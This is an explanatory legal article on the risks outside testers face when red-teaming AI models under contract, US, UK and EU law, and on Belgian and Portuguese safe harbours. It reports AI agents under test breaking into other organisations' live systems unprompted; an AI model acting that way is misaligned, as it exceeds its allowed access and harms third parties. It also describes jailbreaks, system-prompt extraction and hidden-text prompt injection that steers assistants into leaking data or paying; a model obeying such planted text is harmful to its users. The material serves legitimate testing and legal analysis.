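# Legal safe harbours and advance exemptions for security testing of AI models

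## What does testing a deployed AI model involve, and which laws can it break?

Security testing of an AI model means deliberately trying to make it misbehave, so that its faults can be fixed before they hurt anyone. The companies that build models do a good deal of this testing themselves, but academics, independent security researchers, journalists and occasionally artists do it too. These outsiders mostly test deployed models, meaning models already available to users, and often work without the company's permission, which puts them at legal risk. A tester may breach a contract or break computer-misuse, copyright or privacy law. With some image models, a tester may also break criminal law on child abuse material.

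Lawmakers, regulators and companies can lower that risk by offering a safe harbour, a rule or promise that protects people from punishment or lawsuits if they keep to stated conditions. A public authority can also grant an advance exemption, deciding before any test takes place that a prohibition does not cover a kind of conduct or a particular person. How much either protects a tester depends on what the tester does and which rule the test would break.

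### What outside testers do

Testing a deployed AI model is usually called red teaming, a term borrowed from computer security. A tester picks a behaviour that the provider's policies prohibit, gets access to the model, tries inputs until the behaviour appears or they give up, keeps a record, and then reports or publishes the result. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists what outside testers had found by then. Some models dropped their safeguards when a request was in a language with little training data or used ordinary persuasion techniques. Customers could also remove a model's safety training through the provider's own customisation service.

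Much of what testers look for in AI models falls outside the traditional idea of a security flaw. A chatbot can write hate speech without leaking any passwords, for example. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a common reporting system, therefore defines a flaw as any conditions or behaviours that allow a breach of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. Older protections for hackers, including the US Justice Department's 2022 policy of not charging good-faith researchers, cover the search for security flaws, so they may not protect people testing for other kinds of flaw.

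### Hosted and downloadable models

Most of the legal difficulty comes from where the model runs. A hosted model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, runs on the provider's computers, and users reach it through an account. Every prompt a tester sends is covered by a contract and uses someone else's computer, and the provider can log the prompt and close the account. Other developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produced, for anyone to download. A tester can then run the model on a university server or a desktop computer. This largely removes the risk of breaking hacking laws, because the tester doesn't need an account or access to the provider's computers, but a licence still applies. Meta's licence for Llama 2, for instance, ended a user's rights if the model's outputs became part of intellectual-property litigation.

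Longpre and colleagues found in 2024 that researchers favoured Llama models for this reason. But researchers also want to test hosted systems, because millions of people use them and because a hosted product includes more than its model. *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*, a 2024 paper by Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar, describes the usual arrangement. The user's prompt passes through a safety filter, the provider's software adds hidden instructions, the model generates an answer, and a second filter screens that answer before the user sees it. Downloaded weights include none of these filters, instructions or other software. Some flaws found in one model also affect many others, but a tester can confirm that a hosted system shares a flaw only by testing that system.

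To the knowledge of Longpre and colleagues, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts during public-interest research by early 2024, Midjourney most often. In the one case they name, an artist who was documenting how Midjourney's image generator reproduced copyrighted pictures lost access repeatedly, without warning or refund, at a cost of hundreds of dollars. Midjourney also banned the artist's credit card and email address, which made it difficult to open a new account. The evidence is thin in places because Longpre and colleagues withheld most details to protect the researchers, and it leaves out people who were deterred from testing at all.

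### The rules at stake

| Rule | What it forbids | Who enforces it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms of service | Uses that the provider bans, commonly including attempts to get round safeguards | The provider | Suspension or loss of the account; damages for breach of contract |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), United States | Intentionally obtaining information from a computer without authorisation or beyond it; knowingly sending code or commands that damage a computer | Federal prosecutors; victims with losses of $5,000 or more can sue | Up to one year in prison for simple access, more in aggravated cases; civil damages |
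| Section 1201 of US copyright law | Getting past an access control, a technical measure such as a password check that guards a copyrighted work; supplying tools for doing so | Anyone the act injures, by lawsuit; federal prosecutors if the act was wilful and for gain | $200 to $2,500 in statutory damages per act; up to five years in prison for a first criminal offence |
| Computer Misuse Act 1990, United Kingdom | Knowingly seeking unauthorised access to programs or data; impairing a computer's operation by an unauthorised act | Police and public prosecutors | Up to two years in prison for access, up to ten for impairment |
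| Data protection law, EU and United Kingdom | Collecting or using personal data without a legal basis | National data protection authorities; individuals can claim compensation | Fines of up to €20 million (£17.5 million in the UK) or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Content offences | Making or possessing certain images, above all sexual images of children | Police and public prosecutors | In England and Wales, up to ten years in prison for making such images and five for possessing them; in the US, ten or more for possession |

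Maximum prison sentences under the CFAA range from one year for simple trespass to life where intentional damage to a computer causes a death, according to the Congressional Research Service. EU member states have their own hacking laws, but a 2013 directive requires all of them except Denmark to criminalise gaining access without right by getting past a security measure, at least in cases that are not minor, and to set a maximum sentence of at least two years.

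A single test can fall under four of these rules, and relief from one leaves the others in place. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) supported an exemption from Section 1201 for AI safety research but warned that researchers would still face liability under the CFAA.

### Test A: jailbreak prompts in a hosted chatbot

In Test A, a tester opens an ordinary account with a chatbot, accepts the terms of service, and types jailbreak prompts, which are inputs written to make a model produce what its safeguards are meant to block. The tester records which ones work. The tester does not obtain anyone else's password, and the resulting text is objectionable but lawful to possess.

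Test A broke the contract under the terms that researchers examined. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a brief on seven leading developers, found that company policies did not let researchers jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini even to assess threats to US national security. The most likely penalty is account suspension, which a company can impose without going to court. A promise not to sue would not prevent suspension, so *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that protection cover it as well as legal liability.

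It is harder to say whether Test A is also a federal crime. American appeals courts disagreed in 2020 about what it meant to exceed authorised access, and *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020) warned that merely testing in ways contrary to the terms of service could violate the CFAA. The Supreme Court undercut that theory a year later in *Van Buren v. United States*, which concerned a police officer who took money to search a police database he was entitled to use. Under the Court's "gates-up-or-down" approach, a person who may enter an area of a computer does not commit the offence by entering it for a forbidden purpose. The offence is obtaining information from areas that are off limits to that person, such as particular files, folders or databases.

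A chatbot isn't clearly divided into areas the way a computer is divided into folders. A jailbreak therefore crosses a boundary only if the prompt box and the model behind it count as separate areas. Albert and colleagues conclude that liability is plausible but not certain, because the *Van Buren* opinion supports both readings. In some passages, the violation is entering a closed area. On that view, the tester never enters, like someone who talks through a shut door and tricks the occupant into revealing a secret. In other passages, obtaining off-limits information by any route is enough.

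Kilovaty (2024), in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime*, goes further. He treats the code that blocks forbidden content as a gate, so that deliberately getting past it is access without authorisation. His main analogy is SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form to extract records the site never meant to release. Legal scholars regard that as illegal, and Kilovaty sees no reason to treat prompts differently. The analogy works well for a prompt that extracts stored private data, but less well for Test A, where the chatbot composes new text in reply to a question. Kilovaty answers that newly generated text is still information obtained from a computer. That may be right, but it does not show that the text came from somewhere off limits. He also concedes that courts may have to separate a real barrier from a mere speed bump, and a safeguard that yields to a cleverly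 worded sentence looks rather like a speed bump. The narrower reading seems better for Test A, and it also fits the Supreme Court's worry about criminalising a "breathtaking amount of commonplace computer activity".

The CFAA's separate ban on causing damage is less of a threat to testers. Courts have generally held that disclosing information is not in itself damage, so a prompt that only produces text should fall outside the ban, but one that crashes the service or corrupts what other customers receive could violate it. Companies have sometimes used the word "hacking" more loosely. In a 2024 filing asking a court to dismiss a copyright claim by the *New York Times*, OpenAI alleged that the newspaper had "hacked" ChatGPT with deceptive prompts.

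Section 1201 is less directly relevant. According to *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025), the risk is greatest where research involves bypassing encryption, authentication or CAPTCHAs (the puzzles that screen out automated visitors), as some attacks on machine-learning systems do. Researchers who bypass no technical measure have a good argument that the section does not apply. A chatbot's content filter probably does not control access to a copyrighted work, but the law was uncertain enough that researchers asked the US Copyright Office for an exemption, which it refused in 2024.

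Under Britain's Computer Misuse Act, access is unauthorised if the person lacks consent for that kind of access. The House of Lords held in 1999 that an employee with authority to open some customers' accounts could still commit the offence by opening others. A provider could similarly argue that its terms of service withhold consent for jailbreaking. Britain has no ruling like *Van Buren* that would weaken that argument, but a prosecutor would still have to prove that the tester knew the access was unauthorised.

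### Test B: hidden text and a second firm's data

Test B targets an AI assistant that reads web pages, sorts email, or shops for its user. The tester hides instructions in a page or message that the assistant will read, then checks whether it follows them and hands over data held in another firm's service, such as a mailbox or a shopping account. Khanna's *Ignore Prior Instructions* describes attacks of this type that security researchers have documented, including a page whose hidden text gave complete instructions for a $5,000 payment.

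Besides the tester and the assistant's provider, Test B involves the firm that holds the data and possibly a person whose data it is. Each has separate rights, so the provider's permission does not bind that firm.

The CFAA is a worse fit for this test than for Test A, because the tester never directly accesses the other firm's computers. Albert and colleagues reason that the assistant's unknowing user does the accessing, which makes whoever planted the text less likely to be liable. A prosecutor could answer that the deceived user is only a conduit, but Albert and colleagues call that a novel theory that a court might not accept.

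The Ninth Circuit has since dealt with a related question in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), which concerned an assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser that shopped on Amazon for its users. In March 2026 a district court had barred Perplexity from letting the assistant into the store, but the Ninth Circuit vacated that order on 4 August. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), it was the first federal appeals court to consider how the CFAA applies to AI agents. Wu's *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* (2026) explains the court's reasoning that, because the assistant ran through the browser on the user's own machine, it was the user who accessed Amazon's computers, with the assistant's help. The judges left open what would follow if the provider controlled the agent more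 closely, and many agents now run on their provider's servers.

The case concerned an AI company's liability and did not directly address testers, but its reasoning about who is "accessing" a service affects them. A careful tester will run Test B on their own accounts, filled with invented data, and so will both plant the text and be the user. On the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, that tester is the one who accesses the second firm's service. With a valid login, that is probably not a problem under the CFAA. The risk is greater if the second firm has told the tester to stop, because an older Ninth Circuit ruling, which the judges did not overrule, required Facebook's consent as well as its users' once Facebook had withdrawn permission.

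The Computer Misuse Act is a closer fit. The offence covers anyone who causes a computer to perform any function with intent to secure unauthorised access to data held in any computer, or to enable such access. That includes a person who plants hidden text in the hope that a stranger's assistant will open the stranger's mailbox, even if the person never logs in. Testers can avoid this by using their own accounts and invented data, since the account holder then consents to the access, though the second firm's terms may still forbid it.

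Privacy law also applies when a test exposes real people's data. If the assistant returns somebody's messages, the tester has collected personal data and needs a legal basis for holding it, whatever the motive. In the United Kingdom, it is also an offence, punishable by a fine, to knowingly or recklessly obtain personal data without the consent of the organisation that controls it. Testers can also collect personal data by accident in Test A, when a chatbot reproduces private details from its training data.

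### Test C: images that are a crime to make

In Test C, a tester checks whether an image model will produce material that is illegal to make or possess. The main example is sexual images of children. If the safeguards fail, the test itself breaks the law, because the tester has made an illegal image and has it on a computer.

Test C is illegal even if the tester downloads the weights and runs the model on a private machine. The UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) confirms that creating, possessing or distributing child sexual abuse images is already a crime when AI generated them. US federal law also covers computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from those of a real child. A company's permission does not make the test legal, because a company can waive its own claims but cannot stop a prosecutor from bringing charges. According to PublicTechnology's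 *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025), developers could also be criminally liable for making and possessing the images, even to test the safety of their own models.

Reporting a flaw can also create legal risk. Longpre and colleagues describe strict-liability cases, in which possessing or submitting the evidence may itself be illegal. Of the twelve reporting systems they compared in 2026, only one offered guidance on child abuse material.

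Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* will make it a crime in England and Wales to make or adapt a thing for creating child sexual abuse images, or to possess or supply one, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. Parallel provisions cover Scotland and Northern Ireland. The offence did not come into force when the Act became law. Ministers say that it targets offenders who optimise models for abuse and will not criminalise AI developers. But a researcher who retrained a downloaded model to test how easily its safeguards can be removed might still have adapted such a thing, and would then need a defence.

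### When the decision falls

The Act provides two routes to a defence. Under the first, a defendant must prove that the act was for the prevention, detection or investigation of crime. A researcher who relied on it would have to run the test, face the charge, and persuade a court. Under the second, the Secretary of State can make regulations that let relevant organisations carry out testing, so an organisation with that authority knows its legal position before it generates anything. The minister Hanson (2025), in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, listed extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images alongside child abuse material as subjects for such tests.

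The first route is after-the-fact protection, where a prosecutor, court or company decides once the test is over that the tester should not be punished or sued. The second is an advance exemption, which a public authority grants before the test. This may be a class exemption, which covers anyone whose conduct fits its description, or a named authorisation for an identified person or organisation, usually with conditions.

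Whether protection is given in advance or after the fact depends on when somebody decides about the particular tester. A company's safe harbour is normally published long before anyone relies on it, and so is a prosecution policy, a statement of when prosecutors will not bring charges, but both are still after-the-fact protection. The safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed works this way by design. Anyone may test without applying for approval, and protection depends on whether the researcher turns out to have followed the law and the disclosure rules, "determined ex post". In 2024 Meta and Anthropic reserved sole discretion to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, so the company with the complaint would also judge the researcher's defence.

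The US Copyright Office's existing class exemption for good-faith security research lifts the Section 1201 ban in advance, and no official vets the people who use it. If a copyright owner sues, a court still has to decide whether the researcher acted in good faith and whether the project was security research. Researchers can therefore be sure that the exemption exists but less sure that it covers them. A named authorisation removes most of that doubt because the authority has already decided who may test and for what purpose. The only remaining question is whether the tester kept to the conditions.

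The difference may be tolerable for Test A, because a tester who guesses wrong will most likely lose an account. In Test C, the offence is complete as soon as the image exists, and a tester who guesses wrong about a defence risks prison.

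## How far do US prosecutors and courts protect a good-faith tester?

The CFAA has no exception for research. Someone who tests another company's chatbot in the United States relies on two kinds of after-the-fact protection. Federal prosecutors have published a policy of not charging good-faith security researchers, and judges have narrowed what counts as unauthorised access. The policy limits only federal criminal charges, while the rulings also limit private lawsuits. But according to *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research*, it was still unclear in 2025 how the Act applies to attacks on AI models.

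### The Justice Department's 2022 policy

In May 2022 the Justice Department replaced its 2014 policy on charging CFAA cases, and for the first time told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. The new policy is section *9-48.000* of the manual those prosecutors follow. It defines this research as accessing a computer solely to test for, investigate or correct a security flaw or vulnerability. The researcher must work in a way designed to avoid harm to individuals or the public, and must use the results primarily to promote the security or safety of that class of product or service, or of its users. Looking for flaws in order to extort a product's owner does not count. The definition comes from the Register of Copyrights, the head of the US Copyright Office, who had recommended it for an exemption from Section 1201.

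The word "solely" could cause trouble for people with a second motive, such as a newspaper gathering evidence for its own lawsuit. The condition about harm concerns how testers designed the test, so a careful test that causes harm can still qualify.

If the available evidence shows that a person did good-faith security research, and meant to, the prosecutor "should decline prosecution". For anyone outside the definition, the decision depends on how the prosecutor weighs seven other factors. One is the value of deterrence, which may be greater where the accused used a novel technique, and many attacks on AI models are novel.

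Other parts of the policy protect people whether or not they are researchers. Prosecutors will not allege that someone exceeded authorised access unless computer code or configuration, rather than a contract, divides the computer into areas, and the accused entered an area that was closed to them. They also may not base such a charge solely on the terms of service of a web service open to the general public, including sites where anyone can register, free or for a fee, without a person approving the account. The department gives the examples of using a pseudonym on a social network that prohibits pseudonyms and creating fictional accounts on a rental website. Most people get access to a chatbot by registering in this way. A tester whom a company has vetted for a special access programme fits this passage less neatly than a member of the public who signs up for a paid account.

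Prosecutors must also consult the department's computer crime section before they charge anyone under the CFAA. If the section objects formally in writing, they must inform the Deputy Attorney General's office before going ahead. To allege that a defendant exceeded authorised access, they need that office's approval if the section has advised against it. These rules would make it hard for a local federal prosecutor who misunderstands AI testing to bring a case alone.

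The policy gives testers no legal rights. It is guidance for government lawyers, and the department states that it creates no benefit "enforceable at law", so a defendant cannot get a charge dismissed by showing that prosecutors ignored it. Krebs on Security, a cybersecurity news site, reported that lawyers were still advising researchers to be careful, partly for this reason and partly because companies remain free to sue. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wrote in *DOJ's New CFAA Policy is a Good Start* (2022) that the policy does nothing about state anti-hacking laws, some of which it considers even broader than the CFAA. The department can also change the policy at any time. Federal prosecutors normally have five years to bring a charge, so a test that is safe under today's policy could lead to a prosecution under a later one.

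### Tests for bias and harmful output

The policy covers people who look for a "security flaw or vulnerability". A researcher who checks whether a chatbot gives worse advice to women, or can be talked into racist abuse, may be looking for neither. In April 2024 HackerOne, a company that runs reward programmes for people who report flaws, submitted its *Request to Develop a Charging Policy under the CFAA*, which asked the department to extend the policy to good-faith red teaming for harms other than security ones, such as discrimination, toxic content and misinformation. The department had accepted much the same argument under copyright law a day earlier, when the head of its computer crime section wrote to the Copyright Office to support an exemption from Section 1201 for research on AI bias.

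The nearest thing to an answer came that September in a speech by Nicole Argentieri, who then led the Justice Department's Criminal Division (*Principal Deputy Assistant Attorney General Nicole M. Argentieri Delivers Remarks*). She said that AI red teaming could help protect people against discrimination and bias, and that much outside research "can be lawful" when researchers act in good faith and do no harm. She also announced that the department's computer crime section was revising its 2017 advice on vulnerability disclosure programmes to cover AI systems, and that the department would listen to researchers' worries about criminal law. That advice is for organisations that want to invite testers, and it does not tell prosecutors what to do about a tester whom nobody invited.

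In October 2025, HackerOne told the White House science office in *Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the Justice Department's charging policy still did not explicitly cover AI testing and that the department had taken no action. In January, Johnson (2026) reported in *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* that HackerOne had since written a safe harbour for companies to adopt in the absence of further guidance from the department.

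HackerOne is right about the wording, but the gap matters less for Test A than HackerOne's letters suggest. A tester who coaxes hate speech out of a hosted chatbot through an ordinary account may not be a security researcher, but prosecutors still may not charge them solely for breaking the terms of service, whatever their purpose. The gap is more serious for someone who goes beyond an ordinary account, for example by entering a staff-only interface to study a hiring model for bias, or whose test crashes the service. The rule about contracts limits charges based on access, and the CFAA's main damage offence, knowingly transmitting code or commands that harm a computer, does not depend on access. A security researcher accused of that offence could still rely on the instruction to decline prosecution, but a bias researcher might have nothing to rely on.

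A jailbreak looks more like a vulnerability than a biased answer to an ordinary question does, because it defeats a safeguard. A prosecutor could reasonably treat a jailbreak as a vulnerability, but the Justice Department has not said that it does.

### Breaking the terms, beating the safeguards

Before *Van Buren*, many courts let companies sue customers under the CFAA, a hacking statute, for breaking a website's terms of service. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) concludes that the ruling ended this practice. The Ninth Circuit has also held, in *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*, that collecting publicly available data from a website is not access "without authorization", as Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) notes.

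Doubt remains because the Supreme Court did not say that only technical barriers can make access unauthorised, and because the Ninth Circuit, in the older case *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, treated access after a cease-and-desist letter as unauthorised. The Justice Department likewise regards people as unauthorised once they receive and understand a clear written message revoking their access.

Getting past a model's safeguards is a harder case than breaking the terms, because a safety filter is computer code. The department's charging conditions still fit it badly. They require an area of the computer, such as a file, folder, account or database, that the accused was unconditionally forbidden to enter. A filter screens the model's output for every user, and a jailbreaker enters prompts in the same place as an ordinary customer. Using a prompt to extract stored material is legally riskier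 for the tester. Such material includes the hidden instructions that a provider adds to each prompt, which Albert and colleagues explain are kept secret for competitive reasons. Extracting those instructions, or another customer's conversation, looks much more like opening a closed folder than getting the model to write text its filter is meant to block.

A weak safeguard will not necessarily help the defence. Kilovaty worried about how to tell a real barrier from a speed bump, but the department says that a barrier can help to show that the tester knew the access was unauthorised, even if it was not impenetrable or did not succeed.

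Scholars disagree about where this leaves prompt injection, the use of text to make a model ignore its instructions. Albert and colleagues find liability plausible but uncertain, even for a tester acting in good faith. They also explore a defence under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. A prompt is usually a sentence in English, and punishing someone for writing one is not quite the same as punishing them for using a stolen password. They ask whether the answer should change if the attacker writes in code or makes a picture out of typed characters. Courts have not settled how far the defence would go.

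Kilovaty (2025), in *Hacking Generative AI*, argues that these attacks are crimes but wants prosecutors to pursue only a limited set of harmful and dangerous ones. This would spare most people who play with chatbots but do less for safety testers, who have the most reason to find out whether a model will write malicious code and would have to trust a prosecutor to distinguish their tests from harmful attacks. Obtaining information worth more than $5,000 can also turn a minor CFAA offence into a felony, and Kilovaty admits that it is unclear how to value what a model writes on request.

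Khanna reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about hidden text. The person who plants it puts words on their own page, and the assistant that reads them has permission to be there, so nobody bypasses an access restriction. Khanna also doubts that ordinary language counts as a "program, information, code, or command" under the damage offence, and proposes widening the Act to cover anyone who compels an authorised system to act outside its user's objectives. Under that wording, a tester who runs Test B on their own assistant would be safe, since the tester is the user, but one who leaves the text where a stranger's assistant might read it would not be, unless Congress also added an exception for research.

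### What the Perplexity ruling adds

Before *Amazon v. Perplexity* reached court, Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its AI products out of the store, and Perplexity had chosen not to label its agent in a way that would have let Amazon block it. The district court ruled for Amazon, and Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State, Federal Law* (2026) presented the ruling as a sign that breaking a site's terms might again support a CFAA claim. The Ninth Circuit later vacated the ruling.

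The Ninth Circuit looked closely at how the software worked. According to National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website*, the assistant sent screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which sent back instructions on where to click. Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's. The statute punishes "whoever" gains access, and the court described the assistant as "a tool, not a person".

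McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, highlights another part of the court's reasoning that may matter more to testers. The judges relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real doubt about a criminal statute in favour of the person it might punish. They worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users of AI agents to prosecution. A jailbreak case would involve the same kind of doubt, so a tester's lawyer could make the same argument.

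The court did not decide whether Perplexity lacked authorisation or whether Amazon had suffered the $5,000 loss it needed to show, as the law firm ZwillGen points out. The appeal concerned a temporary order, and the case has gone back to the district court. The judges also said that Amazon could still regulate its users through its terms of service, and testers are users. The law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against Perplexity's customers instead.

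Judges can also punish prompt injection without using hacking law. *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* (Bush and Gray, 2026) describes a Connecticut man who represented himself in court and hid white text in his filings, telling any AI that reviewed them to agree with him. In August 2026 a judge sanctioned him under the rules that require filings to be made in good faith. He was trying to win a case, so the decision is little evidence of how courts would treat research, but it is a warning against testing hidden text on a court, or on anyone else whose own rules apply.

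### If a company accuses a tester

Legal trouble often starts with a letter from the company. Albert and colleagues cite an online archive, begun by the website Attrition.org, of companies' legal threats against security researchers over several decades. Many threats go no further, but a tester who logs in again after reading a letter that withdraws permission is in a worse legal position than one who repeatedly broke the terms before it arrived. Opening a second account after a ban may carry the same risk, since the company has already clearly refused access.

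The company may then sue for breach of contract, for violating the CFAA, or both. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, a company bringing a CFAA claim like Amazon's must show intentional access without authorisation or beyond it, information obtained from a protected computer, and at least $5,000 in damages. It needs to show only that each is more likely than not. Good faith is not itself a defence, but the tester can argue that the account was open, that nothing blocked their access, or that the company lost nothing.

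The money requirement may be a lone tester's best argument. A few hundred prompts cost a provider very little, so to meet the requirement the company would probably have to count the time its staff spent investigating. *Van Buren* contains remarks that tie "loss" to technological harm, and some courts have relied on them to stop civil claims. The question is not settled, though. Albert and colleagues cite a 2022 article by Riana Pfefferkorn on companies that count the cost of fixing a disclosed flaw as a loss caused by the person who disclosed it.

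Defending a US lawsuit is expensive even for the winner, because each side normally pays its own lawyers. Perplexity waited nine months after Amazon's complaint for a favourable ruling, and that ruling covered only the temporary order. A company with investors can afford that long a lawsuit, but a graduate student or an artist probably can't, and may delete the findings and apologise instead. The rulings on authorisation do not help a tester who settles before a judge considers the case.

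In criminal cases, the 2022 policy says prosecutors should consult a specialist at every important stage of an investigation. They may act first if electronic evidence might disappear, so they could obtain a tester's account records before anyone has asked whether the work was research. They decide whether the tester acted in good faith when they consider a charge. The tester formally has nothing to prove at this point, but prosecutors decide on the available evidence, and much of the helpful evidence will be the tester's own records, such as a written plan, complete logs, and emails reporting the flaw.

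| Who acts | What they must prove | Standard of proof | Does good faith help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider, for breach of contract | The tester broke a term; for compensation, that this caused loss | More likely than not | Not as a defence |
| Provider or third party, under the CFAA | Unauthorised access or damage, and usually a loss of $5,000 or more | More likely than not | Not as a defence |
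| Federal prosecutors | The tester knowingly gained unauthorised access, or intentionally caused damage | Beyond reasonable doubt | Yes, before the charge, if the work was security research; not as a defence at trial |
| State prosecutors | The elements of the state's own offence | Beyond reasonable doubt | Depends on the state and the prosecutor |

### Tests that reach a third party's computers

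In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI models undergoing security tests had broken into other organisations' live systems. Both companies were testing their own models, but an outside tester who sets an agent a hacking task could cause the same kind of break-in on a smaller scale.

Alston & Bird (2026) observes that a person who knowingly broke into those systems would have committed a crime, but that the question becomes more complex when an agent does it unprompted. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) suggests that prosecutors could use a CFAA offence that covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage". It argues that running a capable model on hacking tasks with its safeguards switched off and some route to the internet could amount to ignoring a known risk, and it cites two precedents. In *United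 States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-copying program spread through university, government and military computers without further direction from him. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), a judge allowed a claim to proceed over a remote software update that had allegedly damaged a car's system.

Neither precedent quite covers a tester whose model escapes. The damage need only be reckless, but the access must be intentional. Morris meant his program to enter other people's machines, and Porsche meant to send the update. A tester who believed that the test environment was sealed did not intend to access anyone else's computer. The argument for liability is much stronger against someone who knew that the agent could reach the internet and told it to break into whatever it found. The Ninth Circuit's view that an agent is a tool would not help that person,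 because the user of a tool is the one who gains access.

A tester who planned carefully can take some comfort from the 2022 policy, because its definition concerns tests designed to avoid harm. Cohen and colleagues recommend that companies record the risk assessment, the containment measures and who approved the test before they reduce any safeguard. An independent researcher could record much the same in a page of notes.

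Federal enforcement may become stricter. An executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register, directs the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to illegally access or damage computers. The order does not widen the offence, and its enforcement section does not mention research.

The owner of the affected computer can also sue, because the CFAA allows a claim by anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation. Cohen and colleagues think that such claims could rest on recklessness or on harm that the tester should have foreseen. The owner might also claim negligence, which requires no intentional access, though many states restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses. In a negligence case, the court would ask whether the tester took reasonable precautions. Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly (2026), in *EFF to Lawmakers*,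 argue that established practices such as stronger isolation and monitoring could have prevented or reduced the harm in OpenAI's incident. A court could easily hold an outside tester to the same practices.

### State AI laws and proposals in Congress

Several states have passed laws on frontier AI (the most capable models), but these do little for testers. Disclose.io, which campaigns for legal protection of security researchers, reviewed ten frontier AI bills from seven states in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026). Four are now law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut, and require large developers to publish safety frameworks, assess catastrophic risks and report incidents. None of the ten bills creates offences or liability for researchers, and none contains a safe harbour for them.

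Disclose.io thinks the laws could still obstruct research indirectly. A developer with a legal duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks has one more reason to refuse any request that looks like hacking, even from someone using a model to test a system with its owner's permission. California's law and others like it concern disasters with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Ordinary tests cause far less harm than that, but developers would apply their filters to any capability that might lead to such a disaster. Disclose.io presents this as an inference and acknowledges that AI companies were refusing such requests before the laws existed, so it would be hard to show that a law caused any particular refusal.

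Connecticut's statute has the most useful wording. It says a cyberattack must involve access "without authorization or in a manner that exceeds granted authorization" and must also corrupt data or a system or put them out of use, so a test that the owner has approved is not a cyberattack. Disclose.io recommends the definition to other legislators, but points out that it only settles which risks a developer has to plan for. It does not stop the developer from treating an approved test as misuse and closing the account.

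The definition helps an uninvited tester even less. *Van Buren* left unsettled whether a jailbreak exceeds "granted authorization", and Connecticut has written that question into a second statute. Test A would probably fall outside the definition anyway, because a chatbot that produces a forbidden paragraph still works and its data remain intact. Test B might fall within it if the hidden text made an assistant delete or alter somebody's files.

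Proposals in Congress have concentrated on developers and the government's own testing. A bipartisan House draft from June 2026 would give a legal basis to CAISI, the Commerce Department centre that evaluates AI models, and have it write voluntary security standards, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports. It would also override state AI laws for three years, which might remove Connecticut's definition. Cybersecurity Dive describes House legislation that would set up government testing centres and a public hackathon for AI models, and renew a law that lets companies and agencies share information about threats without liability. HackerOne asked the Justice Department in 2024 to adapt such protections to AI flaws, but they cover people who share information, not those who run the tests. None of these measures would add a research exception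 to the CFAA. Hackathon participants would have permission only while the event lasted, and anyone who kept probing the same models afterwards would again depend on the 2022 policy and the courts.

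## What must a tester do to qualify for a safe harbour written into law?

Belgium and Portugal have written safe harbours for good-faith testers into law. In both countries, a tester who enters a computer system without its owner's consent avoids punishment if they meet every condition the law lists. Legislators wrote both lists with websites, servers and databases in mind, so some conditions fit AI models badly.

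Belgium acted first, legalising "ethical hacking" from 15 February 2023 even where the hacked organisation had not agreed to it, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2025* (2025). The rules are now in articles 22 and 23 of a 2024 law implementing NIS2, an EU directive on network and information security. Testers report to the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium, a government agency, which also publishes the detailed conditions.

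Portugal followed with Decree-Law 125/2025, which implements the same directive. It adds article 8-A to the national cybercrime law, which exempts testers who meet the conditions from punishment for illegal access and illegal interception. According to the law firm Garrigues, the decree appeared in the official journal on 4 December 2025 and took effect on 3 April 2026.

| Condition | Belgium | Portugal |
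|---|---|---|
| Purpose | No fraudulent intent or intent to harm | Solely to find vulnerabilities and improve security |
| Money | No payment unless the organisation agreed to it beforehand | No economic gain beyond normal professional pay |
| Methods | Only what is necessary and proportionate to show the flaw | Proportionate methods, with a list of banned techniques |
| Deadline for reporting | Short notice within 24 hours, full report within 72 | Immediately |
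| Data obtained | Delete within a reasonable time after the report | Delete within 10 days of the fix |
| Offences covered | Unauthorised access, interference with data, interception, breach of professional secrecy | Illegal access and illegal interception |

### Purpose and payment

The word "solely" in Portugal's law could exclude testers with a second motive, as it could in the US Justice Department's policy. A Belgian court could more easily overlook a journalist's interest in a story. But without the organisation's agreement, testers in Belgium may not use a vulnerability for their own benefit or anyone else's, and a strict judge might count a doctoral thesis as a benefit.

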